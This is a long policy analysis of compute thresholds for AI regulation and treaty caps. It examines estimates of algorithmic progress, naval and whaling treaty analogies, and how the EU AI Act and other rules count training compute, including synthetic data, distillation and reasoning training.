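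Ho has since become one of the study's harsher critics. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, Ho uses updated data to give a much wider interval, from 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho also concedes that the study's equation assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this mistake could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

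### Estimates since 2025

The 2024 study covered only the period up to 2023 and only pretraining, the first large pass over the data. Developers have since improved their models a great deal in later stages of training, so newer studies try to measure capability more broadly. This is difficult because models soon reach near-perfect scores on most tests, and the scores then no longer show which model is more capable.

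Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes that one company trained in the same way, and they average 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

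Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and each with four models. The choice of family strongly affects the estimate because k divides the exponent. The first two families imply falls of about 5× and 4× a year, and the third, which has a lower k, implies 20×. Allowing for error within each family, the range is 1× to 50×.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used a simpler method and got a much higher figure. Using an index that averages ten tests, Scher measured how quickly the smallest training run that could reach each score level shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. These are rates of catching up, so they include everything that makes the work easier for later developers, such as knowing that a given capability is possible or training on an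 earlier model's outputs.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the treaty cap of 10^24, and fast progress strengthens the case for a low cap. The post publishes its data and discusses its own weaknesses, some of which are glaring. At one score level, the fitted line implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold per year. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute about a week later, too soon for a tenfold improvement in the field's algorithms to explain the difference.

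When a critic objected to the influence of Grok 3 and another very large model, Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. A harder objection to answer is that developers increasingly train for the tests, so newer models look better than they are. Scher's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic still thought the method unreliable but forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year, which is not very different from Scher's estimate.

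Other methods give lower figures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5× a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. This measure does reflect later training, but the estimate relies on only two model families to relate compute to task length. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay the same. Ho's review gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho admits that the guess might change from one day to the next.

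| Estimate | Fall per year | Stated range | A 2023 capability of 10^25 would need, after three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gundlach, data and size fixed | 1.6× | none given | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 2024 language-model study | 3× | 1.5×–64× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1×–50× | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI review | 10× | 2×–50× | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Scher, overall view | 20× | 2×–200× | 1.3 × 10^21 |

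The values in the last column span a factor of nearly 2,000, partly because the studies disagree about the facts and partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data, while Scher's includes every advantage of developing a model after someone else has. A treaty limit based on danger should probably use something closer to Scher's definition, because the limit stops working once anyone can train a dangerous model below it, however they learned to do so. This is a reason to expect gains of more than 3× a year, but a much weaker reason to expect 20× a year for three years, which no study has shown.

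### Whether small training runs share in the gains

The formula uses the same g for every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They took a small modern language model, removed inventions of the past decade one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the inventions they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for the inventions they couldn't test brought the total to under 100×. The 2024 study implies about 22,000× over roughly the same years.

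They attribute this to a few inventions that help more as training runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and got a total gain of about 3,360×. Most of it came from the transformer, and most of the rest from the better split between parameters and data that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

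If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like algorithmic progress over time comes from larger training runs. Algorithmic progress would then weaken a fixed cap more slowly, because the cap would keep developers from getting gains that appear only in bigger runs. It would also make new algorithms of this kind harder to find, since they can look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

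This is the most hopeful argument for supporters of a cap, but it has weaknesses. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extending a line across several powers of ten. The study also covers no inventions after 2023. A cap of 10^24 is about 77 times the scale at which the 3,360× gain was calculated, so developers under that cap would already have the benefit of the transformer and of Chinchilla's split, and would lose only gains that appear at still larger scales. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

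The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline, which makes it harder to adjust a threshold by that rate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models that all use one modern design, in which only part of the network processes each word. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the design gives the same twofold advantage over transformers at every size. A treaty that referred to "the rate of algorithmic progress" would therefore need to specify the baseline.

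### Why the rate is hard to measure and does not hold steady

The obvious way to measure progress at the frontier is to train models with old and new methods at several sizes and compare them. But a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and companies have little reason to spend that on a model that uses obsolete methods. A fair comparison would also require careful tuning of the old methods at each size, and this kind of tuning took the field years for transformers.

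Researchers measuring algorithmic progress have to use whatever models companies release, often without knowing how much compute went into them, and this can produce absurd estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

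The rate g also need not stay constant. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.35 units a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 0.69 afterwards. They are cautious about this result because their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Stronger evidence of a change comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and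 the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers cannot fully check these conclusions. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, where progress may be faster than elsewhere.

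Capability depends on both compute and methods, so if capability grows twice as fast while compute grows at its old pace, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they are improving two to three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In the formula, this speed-up multiplies the exponent, so if g used to be 3, it becomes 3², or 9, at double speed and 3³, or 27, at triple speed. At triple speed, the erosion that took three years in the worked example would take one.

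Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and once Tadepalli counts those chips, AI's own share of the acceleration drops below half. A treaty limit on the size of a single training run does little to restrict thousands of small experiments. If those experiments are an important source of better methods, developers could keep getting more capability from training runs that stay within the limit.

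These figures describe one company, and a method that Anthropic keeps secret does not immediately lower the compute anyone else needs. But they make it unsafe for a treaty to fix g permanently at a historical value. Heim and Koessler could reasonably expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually when algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year. At 27-fold a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP when treaty talks began could need less than 10^24 before they finished.

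### More actors and stronger models

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more actors afford to train a model with a given capability, and the performance effect lets each actor train a better model with the compute it already has. The best-funded developers benefit most from the performance effect because they are the first to reach new capabilities.

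*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of the access effect. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The cost of the same computation also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year as chips get cheaper. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 59 in three years. A model that cost $7 million to train would then cost about $120,000, which a small company or a university group could afford.

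Better algorithms also make training runs harder to find. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, so they would need twenty years for 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same 16 chips could match the capability of an original 10^25 run in about nine months. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, they could do it in a week. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, and an inspectorate that looks for large data centres would probably miss them. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a lower threshold can't solve this part of the problem. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, no compute limit would be workable.

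Through the performance effect, better methods also help the developers with the most compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Small developers get the threefold gain too, so they advance without closing the gap. A developer whose compute stays at a hundredth of the leader's current level would take about 4.2 years to match what the leader can do today. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would take two years.

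The first organisations to build a dangerous capability are large, few and easy to identify, and the delay before it spreads gives governments time to examine it. A compute threshold that triggers oversight preserves this advantage, because those organisations cross it first.

A cap could remove most of the richest companies' lead by holding them to an amount of compute that a modest start-up can afford. MIRI estimates that a training run at its proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Better methods would continue to raise what a legal run can achieve, and the next dangerous capability might then appear in many places at about the same time. MIRI's draft treaty pairs the cap with restrictions on research into algorithms, apparently to address this problem. Without such restrictions, a cap would mostly limit what the largest developers can achieve for a while, and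 would do little to stop more developers from reaching a given capability.

### Models below the EU's line

The claim that a fixed number loses its meaning can be tested against real models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was at or near the top of the field when the EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25, just above that threshold. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index that Scher used.

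Several models trained with less compute than the EU threshold have since scored much higher. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored above 40 after about 4 × 10^24 training operations. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored above 60 after about 5 × 10^24 operations. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 after 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than two fifths of the EU threshold and roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

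The index exaggerates the difference. It gives a lot of weight to recent tests, including ones where a model has to use software tools, and hardly anyone was training for such tasks in 2023. The newer models were also trained to reason step by step, and they do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI found a less dramatic improvement on an older test made up of exam-style questions. On that test, gpt-oss-20B does substantially better than GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, with the same training compute, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year.

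In Scher's data, GPT-4 was the first model to score above 20. The smallest training run that could reach that score shrank by about 8.6× a year until July 2025, or about 150-fold in 28 months, which would bring the requirement down to somewhere near 10^23. The worked example, with g at 3, gives a fall only to about 1.6 × 10^24 by the same date. Threefold a year therefore looks too slow for test performance, even after some allowance for developers who train with the tests in mind.

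Some of these smaller models may owe part of their ability to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. How quickly small models caught up could therefore depend on other companies being free to train large ones. Under a strict cap, developers would have no new, stronger models to distill from, and small models might catch up more slowly. But developers could still distill from existing large models unless the treaty also covered those.

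The 10^25 threshold stopped being a good marker of the abilities that seemed worrying in 2023 within about two years, because developers could train models much more capable than GPT-4 without reaching it. It has worked better for identifying the current leaders, since the strongest models of 2025 generally used more compute than those models did. Erben and colleagues prefer this second use because efficiency gains make it increasingly difficult to track a specific level of capability.

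There is also little sign that models below the threshold pose the dangers a treaty would be meant to prevent. MIRI says current frontier models are not yet dangerous in this way, and it wants a very low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. The tests in the index mostly measure general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A high score is some evidence about whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, but nobody has measured how quickly the compute needed for those abilities is falling.

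### How far a danger-based line would have to fall

A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger would have to fall by g every year only if a given capability stayed equally dangerous, and a capability can become less dangerous as defenses improve. Suppose a model can find a certain class of flaw in widely used software. It is very dangerous while the flaws are there, but much less so after the software's owners have used similar models to find and fix them. By the time a hundred other groups can train such a model, there may be few flaws left to exploit.

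One way to write this down is to let a be the yearly factor by which better defences raise the effective compute needed for an unacceptable danger. If the line starts at L₀, then after t years it should be at

L(t) = L₀ × (a/g)^t

If defences don't improve, a is 1 and the line falls at the full rate of algorithmic progress. If g is 3 and a is 2, it falls by a factor of 1.5 a year. Over three years, a line that began at 10^25 would then have to fall to about 3 × 10^24, compared with 3.7 × 10^23 if defences had not improved. If defences kept pace with algorithms, the line could stay at 10^25. The rate of algorithmic progress is therefore the fastest that a danger-based line would have to fall, provided that defences don't get worse.

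That proviso could fail. Heim and Koessler think a threshold should depend partly on the number of malicious actors, their capacity and willingness to use AI, and society's ability to deal with attacks and emergencies. Each of these can get worse. A country that lets automated systems run its power grid may become easier to harm with the same model, which would put a below 1. The bound also depends on using the right g. If the compute needed to give a model the skills for a biological attack were falling faster than the compute needed to reach a given score on tests in general, an average rate would make the line fall too slowly.

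Nobody seems to have measured a, and it probably varies a lot between dangers. Software companies can release a fix within days, although many customers will take months to install it. Vaccines and controls on the sale of synthetic DNA take much longer to put in place. The argument is weakest for the danger that motivates the proposed cap of 10^24, a superintelligent system that escapes human control. MIRI warns that such a system may be impossible to contain once it exists. If so, society could not adapt after the first one appeared, and drafters who share that fear should assume a is close to 1.

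## What counts as training compute, and how exactly it can be counted

The size of a training run, which the calculations so far have treated as known, depends on how compute is counted. Two reasonable counting rules can put the same model on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Negotiators faced this problem long before AI, when they set limits on warships and later on whaling.

### Warships and whales

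The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by weight. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and a cruiser 10,000. Navies had weighed their ships differently, so the treaty defined one measure, standard displacement. This was the weight of a ship ready for war, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Britain had wanted fuel left out because its ships had to carry enough to cross oceans to the empire, and counting that fuel would have forced them to give up guns or armour.

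Designers made full use of whatever the rule left out. Britain's County-class cruisers measured just under 10,000 tons by the treaty's definition but weighed more than 13,000 with full tanks. The US Navy listed two 36,000-ton aircraft carriers at the legal maximum of 33,000 by relying on a clause about extra protection for existing battleships. The later London treaty of 1930 exempted warships of 600 tons or less from its totals, so Japan built torpedo boats of about that size and armed them with weapons meant for much larger ships. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of its crew.

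Other governments lied about their ships' displacement. Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit in the 1930s and announced the battleship *Bismarck* at that figure, although it displaced nearly 42,000 tons. The Washington treaty gave nobody the right to board a ship and check. An outside observer can see how deep a ship sits in the water, but can't work out its standard displacement without knowing the shape of the hull below the waterline and how much fuel is aboard. The British learned that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over 10,000 tons only because an explosion in 1936 forced it into the dockyard at Gibraltar.

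Whalers had a much simpler rule. From the 1940s, governments limited the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", at first to 16,000 a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based on how much oil each species yielded. All the fleets shared one limit, and the season closed when their combined catch reached it, so time was a captain's scarcest resource. A blue whale brought in twice as much oil as a fin whale for a single chase. Whalers kept killing blue whales wherever they found them, while the more numerous fin whales kept the fleets in business. The Antarctic catch of blue whales fell from about 9,000 in the 1946–47 season to about 1,000 in the early 1960s, because so few were left. The International Whaling Commission gave up the unit in 1972.

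Anyone on a factory ship could apply the blue whale unit, but it did harm because its exchange rates were unrelated to how many whales of each species hunters could safely take. Standard displacement was a better measure, since a ship's weight without fuel is a fair guide to its guns and armour, but it was very hard to check. A rule for counting compute can also measure the wrong thing or be hard to check, and some of the proposed rules would have both problems to some degree.

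### Two formulas

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

As in the scaling law, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Only active parameters count towards N, because some models use just part of the network for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations per token. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N.

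Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25. The simple figure is about 6% too low, mostly because it omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text. That computation grows with the length of the text, and about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts.

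The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = n × H × L × U

Here n is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, they would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The weak point is utilisation, which usually lies between 20% and 60% for language models. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess U could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

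Developers know their own utilisation, and for them the two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of 1.4×, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An earlier study they cite found that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. Frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, so a factor of 1.4 equals about three months of growth. That hardly matters for a trigger meant to find the leading models, but it matters more to a developer near a cap, whose run might come to 8 × 10^24 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other.

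Both formulas can badly miscount compute when most of the work is something other than ordinary training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Applying the first formula to the positions it learned from would miss more than 99% of the compute. The hardware formula would include all of it, but only if someone had decided that the search counted as training.

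The hardware formula is also easier to verify, because a cloud company already has most of the figures, whereas parameter and token counts are often trade secrets. But chip logs don't show what the chips were doing, so if the rule excludes some activities, the inspector has to trust the developer to say how much chip time went to each.

For now, governments mostly rely on developers to report their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check reported compute or discover undisclosed runs. The EU's AI Office has since sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

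### What goes into the total

The AI Act counts "the cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Under Recital 111, this covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Much remains undefined, and two documents from 2025 were meant to clarify it.

Erben and colleagues propose to count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the current state of the model. They also suggest that developers needn't track minor items in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the authorities ask.

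The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) go further. They state that, for the 10^25 threshold, providers should as a general rule count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

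| Item | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated by another model | Excluded | Counted, including discarded text, unless the data are public |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Usually excluded | Excluded |
| Running a teacher or reward model | Counted if the output depends on the model in training | Not listed, but seems to fall under the general rule |
| A model built from several finished models | Only the largest of them | All of them |
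| Low-precision arithmetic | Operations actually performed | Every operation equal |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

The clearest disagreement is over **synthetic data**, the model-generated text that developers increasingly use for training. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it, because a dataset can be reused for any number of models and auditors can't easily tell which model produced it. They admit that recital 111 supports counting this compute. The Commission follows the recital and includes discarded samples, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, though phi-4 is an extreme case.

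In **distillation**, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". Both sets of rules exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. This is defensible, because one teacher may have many students and nobody knows how to divide its compute among them. But the exclusion is also the most useful gap in the rules for a developer who wants a strong model with a low official count. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

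**Reward models** raise a similar difficulty. These separate models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its scores. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them and doesn't mention the compute used to run them, which at least one developer has decided to include. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, follows the Commission's hardware formula and adds 32 separate chips used only to score answers throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. The developers measured utilisation on their small model and applied it to their large one, so even a careful count involves some guessing.

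**Merged models** can have very different compute totals depending on the counting rule. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, into one larger model that sends each token to the most suitable part. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and leaves the combined model below the EU's threshold. They recognise that developers might use this rule to hide compute but have seen no sign of it. The Commission would count all ten, for a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The first count probably understates the combined model's capability and the second probably overstates it, since ten models joined together are rarely as good as one trained with ten times the compute.

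**Low-precision arithmetic** uses numbers with fewer digits. Halving the number of bits typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second, and a model trained this way is almost as good for the same number of operations. It is therefore reasonable to count operations equally at every precision in common use, as the Commission does. The rule fits less well with more radical methods such as BitNet, a design in which simple additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the first formula might then fall to about 0.16, at which rate a run the size of Llama's would count as roughly 10^24 operations. They derived that figure from energy use, not from a count of operations, so it is a doubtful conversion rate. The laws also differ in what they count. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, while California's law includes integer operations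 as well. Export controls on computers had to change their unit as hardware changed, and a treaty on training might have to do the same.

**Discarded runs** cause less argument. Both documents leave out abandoned training branches and experiments that only informed the researchers. Including them would mean counting years of a company's research toward each new model. But without them, the official total is a poor guide to how much compute the company used to develop the model.

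The Commission also lets a provider use any estimation method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues had wanted providers to report the results of both formulas and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), partly because a large gap between the two results would alert regulators to something missing, but the Commission did not require this.

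There is little sign that the counting rules have changed since. They did change while the Commission was drafting them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, shows that the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose rose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in about three months. Mayer Brown's July 2026 legal update, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives 10^23 and mentions no new way of counting. However, it gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the guidelines, so the Commission may have reissued them.

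### One model under two rules

Consider an imaginary model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its own training takes

6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A quarter of those tokens, 3 trillion, came from a larger model that belongs to the same developer and has 400 billion active parameters. The larger model wrote 5 trillion tokens, and the developer threw away the worst 2 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the model makes a prediction but learns nothing from it. The synthetic data therefore took

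2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model itself had taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Rule | Total | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---:|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission, dataset kept private | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |
| European Commission, dataset published | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| A rule that also counts training the larger model | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

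The model is identical in every row, so it is odd that the developer in the third row escapes the threshold by putting the dataset on a public website. This works because the Commission doesn't count compute spent on public synthetic data, since nobody can reliably tell such data from the rest of the internet.

The margin of error adds to the confusion. If a developer kept its dataset private but estimated its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure would lie within 30% of that estimate. Providers aren't allowed to deliberately underestimate, but this would be hard to prove.

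The EU can tolerate this because the Commission may still place the model in the systemic-risk class by its own decision. A treaty cap would have no such fallback unless its drafters included one. Governments that suspected each other could each find a defensible counting rule under which the other was cheating. The American government did much the same with Soviet nuclear tests while the two sides lacked an agreed way to measure them. The remedy is to settle the rule in advance and in detail. Erben and colleagues warn that, even then, each definition gives developers a reason to design systems that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. Naval architects responded to the treaty limits of the 1920s in a similar way.

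### When somebody else finishes the model

When a developer keeps training its own model, the Commission counts all the compute used before and after release toward the same model. This includes compute a contractor uses on the developer's behalf. An unconnected company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

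If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the applicable limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission concedes that few modifications are this large today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

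The one-third threshold for modifications looks too high. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its own base model. This took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining and raised the score on a hard mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. An outside company doing the same work would have stayed well under the threshold. The rule also doesn't add up modifications by different companies, so several could each contribute 30% in turn without any of them becoming a provider.

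California's law, by contrast, adds a developer's modifications to the compute of the original training run. On a plain reading, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, if that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has a frontier model from the first step. This closes the gap, but it also covers developers who make trivial changes. A cap seems to need a rule like California's, because otherwise one company could train a model up to the limit and another could continue training it.

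### Reasoning training

A more basic objection to the rules discussed so far is that they count all operations equally, although some kinds contribute more to capability than others. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind made this objection in a joint 2025 article. They note that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so a simple total was a reasonable guide to capability. The total has become a worse guide as developers have shifted work into later stages of training.

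Their main example is a comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o is an ordinary language model from 2024. For o1, OpenAI added reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The version of o1 that thinks longest scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. The writers estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

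Using the same compute for more pretraining would have improved the model very little. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, 10% more pretraining compute would have cut the reducible part of the model's prediction error by about 1.5%.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and the compute figure is an informed guess. More importantly, o1 also does far more computation for each answer, so its higher scores reflect both better training and longer reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides firmer evidence because its base model and amount of reinforcement learning are known, although it also learned to write longer answers.

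Adding these operations one for one repeats the mistake of the blue whale unit, which combined unlike things into a total that hid the most important one. It also makes the 20% allowance that Erben and colleagues propose for minor items look generous, because they estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training.

Reasoning training now uses much more compute than it did. Epoch AI and its co-authors reported that its compute was growing tenfold every three to five months and might soon make up most of the total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. Tenfold growth every few months can't have continued for long afterwards, because once reinforcement learning takes half of a company's training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

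This makes the counting rule for reinforcement learning matter far more than it did, because updating parameters is a small part of the work. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports timings for one small experiment, in which a model was trained to suggest approaches to a problem and a second, unchanging model tried them out. A typical step took 413 seconds, of which generating answers took about 300, judging them about 85, and updating the trained model's parameters about 10. These times don't convert directly into operations, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training. The set-up is also unusual. Still, a rule that counted only the updates would leave out nearly all of the computation.

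If a rule counts the generated answers, the growth of reinforcement learning partly restores the usefulness of the total. If a company has to use as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining to stay ahead, the total includes that compute. The extra compute probably improved o1 so much partly because the technique was new and easy gains were still available. Later models have needed more compute for each improvement.

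### Thinking time and tools

A model's abilities also depend on inference compute, the operations it performs when somebody uses it. The same trained model will solve harder problems if it thinks for longer, or makes many attempts and chooses the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute.

It isn't obvious how a treaty limit could account for inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference and expects inference's share to grow. But a company's total inference compute mostly reflects how many customers it has, so a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users would use far more than a dangerous model with one user.

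Compute per task is closer to what matters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, which it calls imperfect, of roughly this form:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The constants a and b set how much weight each kind of compute gets. If they were equal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 by using ten times as much compute on each problem. Nobody has agreed on values for them, and they probably vary by task, since longer thinking helps more with proving a theorem than with remembering a fact. Users also choose how long a model thinks, so inference compute, unlike training compute, isn't fixed when the model is finished. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can increase inference compute after the regulator has completed its review.

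Tools have a similar effect and use no training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors point to Claude Code, an Anthropic product that makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to a computer's files and software. They also show that OpenAI's o3 scores substantially higher when it can use tools. Because o3's training is the same with or without tools, a training-compute threshold doesn't distinguish between the two.

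### Whether a different number would solve it

Regulators can respond to better pretraining methods by changing the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI and its co-authors accept this but think it is probably not enough for the newer techniques, because nobody has a good understanding of how much each one contributes or how they interact.

If the estimates are right, GPT-4o and o1 differ by less than 10% in training compute but by 29 percentage points on the science test. No training-compute threshold could reliably cover o1 and exclude GPT-4o, because the gap between them is smaller than both the 30% error the Commission accepts and the 40% average disagreement between the two standard formulas.

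The writers are right about a period in which some developers have a powerful new technique and others don't, but less clearly right about what comes after. Once every leading developer uses reasoning training, all of their models improve together, and a lower threshold can restore something like the old meaning. But regulators can't make that correction until they know how large the gain is, and by then the models exist. Other new techniques will presumably follow, and each would open the same gap again.

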